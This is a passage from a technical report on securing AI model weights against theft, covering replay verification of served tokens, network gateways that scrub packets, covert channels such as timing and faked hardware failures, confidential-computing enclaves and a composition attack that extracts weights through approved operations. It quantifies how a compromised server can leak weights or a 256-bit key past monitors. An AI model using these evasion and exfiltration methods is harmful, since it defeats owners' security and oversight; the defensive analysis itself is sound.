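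An attacker with the seed did much better. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor never caught this attacker at any of the three rates. Both mixture-of-experts models have three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, including some at wide gaps, which gives an attacker more mismatches to hide among. The test covered only four models, so the extra mismatches could as easily come from the serving software as from the design of the models.

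An attacker who knows the sampling seed is more realistic for an ordinary installation, where the compromised server does its own sampling and needs the seed. Hiding the seed from the server would require moving the last step, choosing the token, to a separate machine. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that a seed stays secret once someone controls the whole server.

Some of the misses may come from the small amount of honest data. The team set its thresholds on 125 honest answers and measured the rates on another 125. Their formula gives an upper estimate of 5.6 percent for the rate of an event that never happened in 125 answers, so an attacker can trigger the event that often without being noticed. An operator with a million honest answers could bring the estimate below 0.001 percent. More data would not help if the attacker's mismatches were as rare and as small as honest ones.

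At the highest leak rate the monitor missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaking a terabyte would still take about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Both attacks, as tested, also rely on the receiver getting the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens along with each answer. Anthropic's interface does not return these probabilities, so the tested attacks would not work there, although a slower version might.

The guarantee against false alarms also requires that the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during the measurement, and that the server was honest at that time. An accomplice who sends unusual prompts breaks the requirement that prompts stay the same. The tests ran one request at a time, so they did not include the changing batch sizes that cause most rounding differences in a busy service.

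### How the earlier alarm did

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran the three-class check of Rinberg and colleagues on the same answers, with an alarm at the first dangerous token. Against the attacker without the seed, the alarm went off on every honest stream and on none of the attack streams. The attacker always chose tokens near the top of the model's list, which the check can class as suspicious but not as dangerous. In honest answers, the noise sometimes leads to a token further down the list, and the check classes a mismatch there as dangerous.

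The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. They expected operators to combine the scores but did not say how. But an operator who followed their paper literally could easily have built a similar alarm.

The test's settings were also lenient. Under the published formula, a token counted as safe unless its total was about 3.5 or more below the prescribed token's. All the tokens in the three-token example would have passed.

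The same data help settle the false-positive rate. In the test with the seed, the earlier alarm went off on 98.4 percent of honest streams for Llama-3.2-3B, which is consistent with about four of the 250 honest answers containing a dangerous token. If each of those four contained just one, the rate would be 0.008 percent of the 52,367 tokens, which is close to the 0.01 percent in the abstract and far below 1 percent. So a low rate per token is compatible with an alarm that almost always goes off within 250 answers.

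### Getting rid of the honest noise

All the difficulties so far arise because an honest server's output can differ from the verifier's re-run. If the verifier could reproduce the server's arithmetic bit for bit, it would accept exactly one token at each position, and a single mismatch would prove that something was wrong. Two approaches to exact reproduction made progress in 2026.

One approach is to record whatever affects the rounding. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that unmodified serving software gives identical results if five things stay the same: the type of GPU, the exact weights, the way the work is divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during operation, so the server has to log one extra number per step. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, whose software adds up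 numbers in whatever order they arrive.

The verifier can re-run the server's work on ordinary processors instead of the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for them that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs. In one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from an attention block of a 4-billion-weight model. The imitation is slow, but the verifier needs to check only a sample of answers. Checking 3,200 answers gives a 96 percent chance of catching a server that falsifies one answer in a thousand. He estimates that checking 3,200 typical answers a day from a large model would take about 30 server processors, including a tenfold allowance for the imitation's overhead.

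Cankaya was writing about agreements between rival countries, where an inspector wants to know what a datacenter computed. Protecting weights is harder in one respect, because a compromised server that can choose its own batch sizes can influence the rounding at near-ties and regain some control over its answers, even if its log is accurate. The batch size would have to come from a scheduler that the attacker does not control.

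The other approach is to make the result independent of the batch. Both vLLM and SGLang offer a mode that does this, but *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. The standard modes are fast but inconsistent. When only the load changed, SGLang gave different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

The slow modes use one conservative routine for each type of calculation. Xin and colleagues found that many fast routines already give the same result in any batch, and that results vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of routines in advance for each installation. On models with 30 and 70 billion weights, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal.

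An exact check by the cheap method also requires the single parallel pass to give the same logits as token-by-token generation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this by comparing the complete set of logits at 384 positions:

| Serving software | Identical on Llama 3.1 8B | Identical on Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 384 | 5 or 192 |
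| SGLang, standard | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 384 or 3 | 5 or 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Where the table gives two numbers, the result depended on which of two attention routines the software used. The official modes can be perfect on one model and almost useless for this purpose on another, so an operator has to test its own combination of model and software. Most of these differences are too small to change a token, but they produce the near-ties that a thief could use.

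Qin and colleagues wrote Vosti, which comes with computer-checked proofs that scheduling and memory management cannot affect the logits. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than either program's standard mode.

Xin and colleagues report that when they generated answers and recomputed the probabilities of the chosen tokens with the same routines and settings, every probability matched exactly. If this holds on a production service, a few percent of extra serving time would remove the near-ties, and the seed would no longer help a thief who has it. The result covers only ordinary generation with a fixed setup. Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. The verifier would have to reproduce that process too.

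Exact replay would still detect a theft only after the answers had been sent, unless the operator held each answer until the verifier approved it. It also would not detect signals outside the text, such as timing, or make the loss of a very short secret less serious.

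## Limiting what can leave through a small network gateway

Replay verification checks only the words of an answer. A compromised server could still hide weights in the technical fields of its network packets, in the timing of those packets, or in an ordinary file transfer. An owner can address all three by physically isolating the machines that hold the weights and connecting them to the outside only through a small device called a gateway or interlock. The gateway limits and records what passes, and a separate checker re-runs a sample of the recorded work. The owner then has to trust the gateway and the checker, but not the GPUs or their software, to keep weights off the network.

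### A plain cap on outbound traffic

The simplest gateway only limits how much data leaves per second. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits of this kind around the systems that hold the company's model weights, and calls them more experimental than its other controls. The company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically.

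The limits work because weights are large. The time a thief needs is

days = 8 × bytes ÷ (bits per second × 86,400)

Anthropic's description gives no figure for its cap. At 10 megabits per second, for example, sending out one terabyte would take 9.3 days, and at 1 megabit per second it would take 93. During that time, security staff could notice the unusual traffic and block it.

Keeping the cap on outgoing data low is difficult because the servers must send answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that inference servers output about a terabyte of tokens a day, and point out that an operator can't easily restrict this output. A cap high enough for a terabyte of answers a day, about 93 megabits per second, would also let out a terabyte of weights a day. The owner therefore needs a separate, much lower limit for everything except answers, and some other check on the answers.

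When a service streams its answer one token at a time, it typically wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, though the token itself is only four or five characters of English. An owner who added the formatting outside the gateway could set a far lower cap on answer traffic.

Anthropic expected its limits to fall over time and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted such isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to deploy inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not focus on matching physical security, which is very important for this design.

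### What the gateway does to a packet

A cap treats all data alike. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that also removes hiding places. As in Cankaya's work on exact replay, they assumed that the datacenter's operator is the suspect and a rival country's inspector does the checking. The gateway sits just inside the point where the datacenter removes users' encryption, so it can read what passes. An outgoing answer goes through these steps:

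1. The gateway overwrites every header field that the server could have chosen freely. Each new connection, for example, starts with a 32-bit number that should be random, and a server could put four bytes of encrypted weights there without anyone noticing.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
3. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the inspector only the hashes, over a separate fiber.
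4. The operator stores the contents. If the inspector later challenges a hash, the operator must produce data that match it.

The gateway fills the random fields by combining two numbers, one from the operator and one from the inspector. Both sides commit to their numbers before revealing them, so neither controls the result. The gateway can't set the fields to zero, because predictable numbers would let outsiders hijack connections. Optical splitters, which are little more than two strands of glass fused together, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere with it.

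Nobody has built the complete device. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, though Cankaya and colleagues cite a reprogrammed network switch that did similar scrubbing at 100 gigabits per second. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The design does not restrict data hidden in incoming requests, so an accomplice outside could still send instructions to a compromised server.

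### What still gets through

Timing remains a risk even after the gateway reschedules packets. In 10 milliseconds, a 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so a server can convey about 19 bits by choosing how many to send. It can convey much more by choosing their order, about 8,500 bits with one packet on each of 1,000 connections. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections. A dishonest operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

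Faked breakdowns are harder to rule out. From Meta's published failure rates, the team estimates that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If an operator faked that many and chose where each one cut off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, each would convey 13 bits, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day.

The answers leak the most data. The team assumes that about 0.1 bits per token, rounded up, can still leak after replay verification. If each of the 200,000 GPUs produced 2,000 tokens per second, 40 megabits could leak per second, or a terabyte in 2.3 days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU runs at full load and every answer carries hidden data. The cluster would produce about 17 times as many tokens a day as OpenRouter handles. Even so, a gateway that cleans up packets achieves little unless something also checks the text.

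### The interlock and unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for ICML 2026, proposes limiting the information in outputs that a permitted computation doesn't explain. The operator's machines can communicate only through an interlock that belongs to the inspector and records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted traffic. The inspector occasionally picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

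Information theory has a standard measure of how well. If the permitted computation gives the tokens that were sent probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

unexplained bits = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − …

A token with a probability of 99 percent adds 0.0145 bits to the total, so 1,000 such tokens add 14.5 bits. A single token with a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits. Unlike a rule that only accepts or rejects each token, this method adds more bits for less probable tokens. A more exact re-run gives the tokens higher probabilities, which leaves less room for hidden data.

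Someone has to redo the computation without exposing the operator's secrets, and the proposal offers three ways:

| Who recomputes | Where | Presumable purpose of the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | An enclosure that the inspector controls | The operator's machine gets no outside help in faking a match |
| The inspector | An enclosure that the operator controls | The inspector's machine cannot carry off weights or customers' data |
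| The operator, with a zero-knowledge proof | Anywhere | The inspector needs no access to the secrets |

The proposal describes a protocol, possible attacks and a plan for a prototype. It reports no measurements, so the only figures for the size of the leak come from replay experiments and estimates like those above.

An interlock can also sit closer to the GPUs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests repurposing or replacing each server's network card, which is easier to retrofit than a change to the accelerator. The report warns that large cloud companies already have their own hardware and protocols for managing and encrypting network traffic. The card's direct access to main memory would also need to be restricted.

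### Re-running work on machines nobody trusts

The checker needs fast GPUs to re-run a large model, but these are among the hardest components to inspect. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper, splits the checker into two parts. The "executor" is ordinary AI hardware that nobody has to trust. The "instructor" is a minimal device that handles hashes, compares results and controls what may leave.

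When the inspector challenges a record, the operator supplies the stored data and the instructor confirms that they match the hashes. The instructor then passes the executor only the inputs and withholds the answer that the operator claims to have sent, because the executor could otherwise return that answer without doing the computation. Finally, the instructor compares the executor's result with the claimed answer.

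Withholding the answer doesn't help if an intruder has planted the same back door in the server and the executor, because both could then alter the answer in the same way. Cankaya therefore wants at least three such checkers, with hardware and software from different sources. The operator, the inspector and a third party would each trust one. The checkers all receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves unless their verdicts agree. They could fit in as few as three server racks because they re-run only a small sample.

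The recording devices are even simpler. Their fixed circuits read the structure of packets and never interpret the contents, so there is little for an attacker to exploit. Each device could guard a group of a few hundred accelerators. The heavy traffic between GPUs that share a model would stay inside the group, so the device would handle only requests, answers, file transfers and management traffic.

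Cankaya cites TrustGuard as a precedent. This device sits between an untrusted processor and its connections to the outside, repeats the processor's arithmetic, and holds back any output until the results match. The circuit description for a prototype is 3,543 lines of code, short enough that a formal proof of correctness is realistic. TrustGuard checks ordinary processor instructions, but an instructor for a language model would also have to manage the model's inputs and compare very large results.

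The architecture avoids relying on TEEs because a rival state is unlikely to trust a commercial chipmaker to resist its own government. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### The trusted parts compared with those of a GPU TEE

Both designs are meant to keep the weights secret, but they depend on different things. The table covers a version of the gateway design that includes replaying a sample of answers.

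| Component | With a GPU TEE | With a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| GPU and its firmware | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Main processor and its firmware | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Guest operating system, drivers, serving program | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Management controller | Untrusted | Untrusted, if its network also goes through the gateway |
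| Chip signing keys | Trusted | Not needed |
| Key service | Trusted | Trusted, if a copy of the encrypted weights exists outside |
| Gateway and its source of random numbers | Not needed | Trusted |
| Traffic log and checker | Not needed | Trusted |
| Building, guards and technicians | Trusted in practice, because of cheap attacks on the memory bus | Trusted |
| Cabling, shielding and power filters | Not needed against software attacks | Trusted |

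"Untrusted" in the last column means that the component can leak only as fast as the gateway and the checker allow. That rate is above zero, whereas a perfect TEE leaks nothing. But one flaw in a TEE can expose the whole file at once, while the gateway still slows the thief down even if every chip behind it has a back door.

The gateway design removes the need to trust the chip designers and a complete operating system, but relies much more on the building and the people who guard it. This suits a developer with its own datacenter. It doesn't protect a model running on a customer's premises if the customer is the suspected thief, because the customer could connect another cable that bypasses the gateway.

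### What a company can take from designs for rivals

A company that guards its own weights can leave out much of this design. It can inspect its own traffic, so it needs neither zero-knowledge proofs nor a way to hide its secrets from the checker. The optical splitters and joint random numbers exist because neither country trusts the other's equipment. Two teams inside one company could still use them to prevent any single administrator from controlling the random numbers or altering the record.

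The isolated perimeter, header scrubbing, fixed packet schedule, signed hashes and random challenges all carry over. The split between a simple instructor and a fast executor also carries over, and it lets the company check its servers without trusting the GPUs that do the checking. Anthropic has started on a related system. By October 2026 it had a prototype that checks whether answers in production come from a particular set of weights, and it was signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures had revealed one harmless error.

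Deterrence is less effective against weight theft. Cankaya assumes a country that wants to cheat undetected, so the risk of failing a single check may be enough to stop it. A thief in another country may not care about being discovered once the weights have arrived. Random checks after the fact therefore protect a company only if the theft takes much longer than the investigation, and the cap on the leak rate slows the theft enough to allow this.

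Collecting answers is also harder for a thief than for a cheating government. A government that runs the datacenter can probably collect every answer that leaves it. An ordinary thief receives only the answers to an accomplice's requests, unless the thief also controls a machine outside the gateway that handles everyone's traffic. The accomplice has to pay for the tokens, and a sudden request for trillions of them would be easy to notice.

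### A thief who needs only the key

All of this assumes that the thief has to move a large file. Suppose instead that the thief has already copied the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, where the owner left them because they were useless without the key. A server behind the gateway has that key, which is 256 bits long. At 0.03 bits per token, sending it takes

256 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 8,500 tokens

or about 30 answers of 280 tokens each. When the attacker had the seed, the monitor by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues could miss leaks at this rate even though it checked every answer. If the checker samples only 1 percent of answers, there is a 74 percent chance that it looks at none of the 30. The thief could even skip the careful method and hide one bit in every token of a single 256-token answer, which has a 99 percent chance of going unchecked.

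At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 8,500 tokens cost 9 cents. A terabyte at the same leak rate would cost about $2.7 billion. Other routes show the same gap:

| Route | Capacity | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any traffic under a plain cap | 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 26 microseconds |
| Answers from 200,000 GPUs, with replay | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days | 6 microseconds |
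| A radio or power-line signal | 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | A quarter of a second |
| Faked hardware failures | 1,250 bits per day | 18 million years | 5 hours |

No practical rate limit protects a key this short, so the owner has to keep it away from any software that can send data. Cankaya likewise says that a leak of even a few bits could matter for the checkers, which handle weights and customers' data on equipment that the inspector controls.

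One remedy is to keep every copy of the encrypted weights behind the gateway too, so that someone who steals the key has no files to decrypt with it. Backups make this difficult to guarantee. Another remedy is to put a hardware security module at the entrance to the perimeter. It would decrypt each incoming file and encrypt it again with a new key that exists only inside. A server could leak the new key, but that key wouldn't decrypt the copy outside. The module would be the only device with the old key, so the owner would have to trust it completely.

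A TEE can do a similar job on each server, but only if the key stays out of the virtual machine. Current confidential GPUs don't allow this. An accelerator that decrypts the weights itself, like Graphcore's experimental chip, could keep the key from an attacker who has taken over the serving program. The attacker might still read the decrypted weights, but would then have to send a terabyte through the gateway.

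The gateway can also compensate for a weakness in attestation, which is that someone with a stolen signing key can forge a report. If the key service accepts connections only from inside the perimeter, a thief outside cannot present the forged report to it.

### Routes around the gateway

A gateway cannot limit data that leaves by another route. Cankaya and colleagues list radio waves, signals on power lines and heat as such routes, and leave all three to physical security. Any chip can produce a weak radio signal by varying its activity, and a change in a server's power use can show up on the wires outside. In the working paper, Cankaya rates radio and power lines as the fastest of these routes. He considers it much more realistic to hold them below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit is low enough to protect a terabyte of weights, but a cryptographic key is so small that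 it could still leak quickly.

The defenses either weaken the signal, with metal enclosures and filters on the power supply, or mask it with noise from a jammer. Military-grade power filters exist, but manufacturers make them in small numbers and mostly assemble and test them by hand. Cankaya's preferred jammer, which would monitor for suspicious signals while transmitting noise, has not yet been demonstrated in hardware.

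A server's management controller usually has its own network connection, which an attacker could use to bypass the gateway, so the owner has to route that connection through the gateway or disconnect it. Even then, the gateway has to pass administrators' logins, software updates and diagnostic readings, and nobody can predict this traffic by re-running the model. An attacker who hid 6 bits a minute in the reported temperature and fan speed of each of 200,000 GPUs could send out 20 kilobits per second. Cankaya and colleagues propose limits on how much of this data may leave, and an inspector can check compliance from the recorded traffic.

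The fastest way to get the weights out is to carry them on a drive. A terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive, which a person can take past the guards in a few minutes. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post about the company's safety policy, argues that a competent espionage team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google with unlimited physical access could extract weights from an inference machine "without too much difficulty". A TEE helps because the drives then hold only encrypted weights, so a thief who wants decrypted ones has to attack the running hardware.

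Servers also leave the building for legitimate reasons such as repair. Cankaya describes a way to check that a machine is empty before it leaves. The checker fills all of the machine's memory and storage with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. If the machine returns them correctly and could not have fetched them from another computer, it has no room left for anything else. He estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. Those drives may contain spare capacity that the check can't reach, so it is safer to destroy them. Anthropic lists secure destruction of storage media among its ASL-3 measures.

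## The software, people and stages that must still be trusted

A gateway cannot protect a model on a customer's own machines, because the customer controls the cables. Developers who sell models this way have to rely on TEEs, and Nvidia has published what it thinks TEEs can do for them. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a confidential virtual machine stops the host's administrator from reading its memory, a thief from taking unencrypted weights off the disk, and anyone from attaching a standard debugger. Nvidia excludes these dangers:

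- a malicious guest image (the file that the virtual machine starts from) supplied by the model provider;
- flaws in the inference code inside the virtual machine;
- an application that logs users' requests;
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service;
- side channels;
- physical attacks.

The malicious image and the logging mainly threaten the customer, whose requests pass through software that the model's owner supplied. The other four threaten the weights. Physical attacks are the most problematic exclusion, because the suspected thief owns the building and can tap the memory bus with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

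Nvidia also lists the parties that the model's owner must rely on. The owner relies on the customer only to keep the machines running and start the software correctly. The other parties are whoever runs the key-release service and the supplier of the confidential-computing software, who provides the measurement tools, sets up the GPU's protected mode and issues patches.

Nvidia thinks the parties can agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network routes and the conditions for releasing the key without needing unrestricted access to each other's source code. It would keep source review for high-assurance deployments. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the code. Their advice seems better for a model that a state might want to steal, because code can match the agreed measurement and still have flaws.

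### Whom existing systems protect

Confidential computing can hide a user's requests from the company that runs the model, or hide the model's weights from a customer or a cloud company. Most of its well-known uses in AI hide users' requests.

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service on September 16, 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated copy of the model on Nvidia GPUs and Intel or AMD processors in confidential mode. In *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, Kerner (2026) reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the customer's data, and that Cohere charges nothing extra. Customers receive an attestation report with every answer, although Kerner could not tell whether the check happens for every request or only when the machine starts. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't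 log or export data. The same hardware should also keep Cohere's weights from the cloud company, although Cohere does not present it that way.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute hides users' requests from Apple. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run so outsiders can inspect them. The system is not meant to hide the weights, which are Apple's own, from anyone. Nvidia says its GPUs will help Apple expand the system.

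Nvidia also lists customers that do want to protect weights. Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights and business data on customers' premises. Deepgram, which makes voice models, does the same with the security company Fortanix. Nvidia describes each example in a single sentence and doesn't say who runs the key service or what happens if a customer opens the server.

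Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and hypervisor under its cloud servers, protects whatever the customer runs. Amazon designed it to give its own operators no access to customers' machines, and promises this in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that outsiders can't easily check such a promise. A third party did review Amazon's claims in 2023. The promise covers Amazon's staff, but Amazon itself stays in the trusted computing base (TCB) because it supplies the hypervisor and the root of trust that signs the attestations.

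| System | What it hides | From whom | Does it guard weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Model Vault | Customers' requests and answers | Cohere and the cloud company | Only as a by-product |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests and answers | Apple | No |
| Dell and SpaceXAI | Weights and business data | Presumably the customer, for the weights | Yes |
| Deepgram and Fortanix | Weights and audio | Presumably the customer, for the weights | Yes |
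| Amazon's Nitro System | Anything the customer runs | Amazon's operators | Yes, if the customer is a model developer |

No leading developer appears to have stated publicly that it trains or serves its main models inside TEEs. Nvidia is trying to change that with Confidential Bare Metal, which it launched on October 21, 2026. A developer using it rents a whole server, manages all the software on it and keeps the cloud company outside the trusted boundary. Google, Microsoft and several smaller cloud companies support Nvidia's confidential computing. But Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, names only one model developer that plans to use the bare-metal version, Cohere.

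The silence of the others is weak evidence, since companies rarely describe their defenses in detail. They also face the practical obstacle of using several kinds of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and OpenAI has ordered chips from AMD and Broadcom. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack writer elsiejang1, reports that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. A developer with mixed hardware could protect its Nvidia servers and still have the same weights unprotected on another chip.

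### Code inside the boundary

A TEE's hardware restricts which software can read the weights, but any of that software can leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in the Linux kernel, the container software Docker, PyTorch or TensorFlow endangers the enclave. Linux alone has about 40 million lines of source code. A model server can leave out most of it, including many drivers, but the remainder is still large, and Nvidia's closed-source software adds to it.

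An attacker doesn't need to be an administrator to reach this code. A user might send a malformed image to a model that accepts images. If the program that decodes the image writes past the end of its buffer, the attacker may be able to run their own instructions inside the TEE, read the weights and send them out disguised as answers. This attack requires no hardware fault, and the TEE's isolation also hides the intruder from the host's monitoring software.

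Programs normally trust the machine they run on, but software inside a TEE must treat its host as hostile. The host carries all network traffic, so it can intercept unencrypted address lookups and send malformed replies to the programs that fetch keys or set up encrypted connections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call an attack on those connections "potentially devastating" if the enclave's software fails to check certificates, because the attacker could then impersonate the key service.

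Isolating programs from each other reduces the damage from a single flaw. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a design in which each group of containers gets its own small virtual machine with its own kernel. This protects each workload from other workloads, but it does less to protect the weights, which must share a virtual machine with the serving program and its libraries.

Approving every piece of code separately does not protect the weights either. Suppose an accelerator accepts only signed operations, and one of them multiplies a layer's weight matrix by a vector and returns the result. If a hostile host supplies a vector with a 1 in position 5 and zeros everywhere else, the result is column 5 of the matrix. By repeating this for each column, the host can get all of that layer's weights using only approved code.

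Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current accelerators have no defense against it. The attack matters most for accelerators that decrypt the weights themselves, because they then take instructions from untrusted software on the main processor. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence. Alternatively, an owner could merge many steps into one large GPU program and verify that it never releases anything between steps. This needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the owner's software harder to write.

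### Proving that code is correct

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none are left. Formal verification can, within limits, through a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

The best-known success is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Australian researchers proved correct in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Later work showed that seL4 prevents programs running on it from reading each other's data if the hardware works as documented, though this result doesn't cover leaks through timing. In 2022, researchers from Columbia University and Arm proved the security of an early version of the firmware that manages Arm's confidential virtual machines.

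Those pieces of a TEE, which isolate one program from another, are small. The proof for seL4 has 23 lines for each line of code. At the same rate, a guest system and serving program stripped down to a million lines would take 23 million lines of proof and 2,300 person-years. Nvidia has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove that a program is free of errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. But outsiders cannot check the result, because the firmware is closed.

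A proof also needs a specification, and "the weights stay secret" is hard to state precisely. Secrecy usually means that nothing a program sends out depends on the secret, but every answer from a model server depends on the weights. The owner would instead have to prove that the server answers each request x with exactly F(W, x, r), the model's output given weights W and a seed r that the server cannot choose, and sends nothing else. This would rule out sending a plain copy of the weights or hiding a message in the choice of words, but not signaling through the timing of responses.

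The computer-checked proofs for the serving program Vosti cover only part of that specification. They don't show that the program never copies the weights elsewhere, and they don't cover the guest operating system or the GPU's firmware.

### AI as attacker and as proof-writer

In May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Thiergart described this as a relatively high bar for an AI model at the time, and much stronger models have since replaced o3. The flaw was in the kernel's built-in file server, which a model server does not need, so it would not have affected a stripped-down guest system.

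When flaws are cheap to find, more groups can attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A criminal group that could never have hired kernel experts may be able to rent AI with equivalent skills.

The owner can run the same search first. RAND recommends that an SL5 organization employ experts to look for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights, and AI should make such a team far less expensive. The owner also has the source code of its own serving program, which an attacker may lack. But after each repair, the owner has to approve the new image and withdraw the old one from the key service. If AI finds flaws weekly instead of yearly, that routine has to become very reliable.

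Models can also write computer-checked proofs, which could reduce the 2,300 person-years. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a small program checks each step. People still have to get the specification right, and the proof has to cover the program itself rather than a simplified version of it. The FlashProve team, for example, wrote proofs for the protocol but only tested the software. Proof-writing probably helps defenders more than attackers in the long run, but only for code that someone has decided to verify, whereas flaw-finding already works on all code.

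### Training, research and backups

Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and mention that an insecure backup could defeat it. But for months before a model reaches a server, its weights are in places that an inference TEE doesn't cover.

Training software regularly saves the weights so that a crash doesn't destroy the run. If it saves a model with two trillion weights once an hour for 90 days, it writes 2,160 copies of 4 terabytes each. The owner can delete most of them, but every copy saved late in the run is nearly as valuable as the finished model.

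One way to close this gap is to harden the training machines as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. The other is to train inside TEEs from the start, so that even the owner never has an unencrypted copy. Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, adds that a TEE could sign a record of the training data and software, which would let users trace a model to its origins. Bursell heads the industry group that promotes confidential computing and does not discuss how much this approach would slow training. Confidential mode already slows training on a single server, and the slowdown would probably be much greater across thousands of GPUs.

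Research is harder to protect than training because researchers keep writing new code. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, need to read its weights and intermediate results, and one line of code in an experiment can write both to a file. Thiergart and colleagues propose doing this work, along with training, fine-tuning and inference, in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks of machines rather than TEEs. These networks run only tested, signed software, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside them.

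That would slow researchers down considerably, and it would still leave open what data they may take out. Someone can work out a layer's weights from its inputs and outputs, so about 400 megabytes of intermediate results can reveal a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns. A rule against exporting weights must therefore also limit intermediate results, and capping the total data exported is easier than judging each file.

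Evaluators can question the model from outside the enclave, but they need the weights to test how easily someone could remove its safety training, because that test requires fine-tuning the model.

Backups and other stored copies remain a risk even when encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could steal an encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to be broken. Changing the key afterwards doesn't protect a copy the thief already has.

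### Chipmakers, factories and signing keys

Bursell explains that the keys behind an attestation trace back to the company that made the chip. The keys that sign the chip's firmware also trace back to that company. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even when an attacker controls the host. This keeps most attackers out but makes the signing key extremely valuable. Anyone who steals it, or can order the manufacturer to use it, could install firmware that turns off the chip's other protections.

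A model owner can do little about a back door in the chip's design. The draft recommends physically inspecting the chips, including with X-rays and electrical tests, and testing some accelerators before accepting a delivery to confirm that they block the host's access and refuse unsigned code. These tests should catch counterfeits and broken features, but a few altered circuits among tens of billions of transistors would be much harder to find. The US government has a program of trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract.

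Buying from several suppliers improves security for some components and weakens it for others. For the links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices from different makers, one behind the other, so that an attacker has to defeat both. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of containing a back door, the chance that both do is 1 percent. But every accelerator that runs the model needs the decrypted weights, so an attacker needs to compromise only one. If a developer runs its model on two brands of accelerator with the same independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one brand is compromised is 19 percent.

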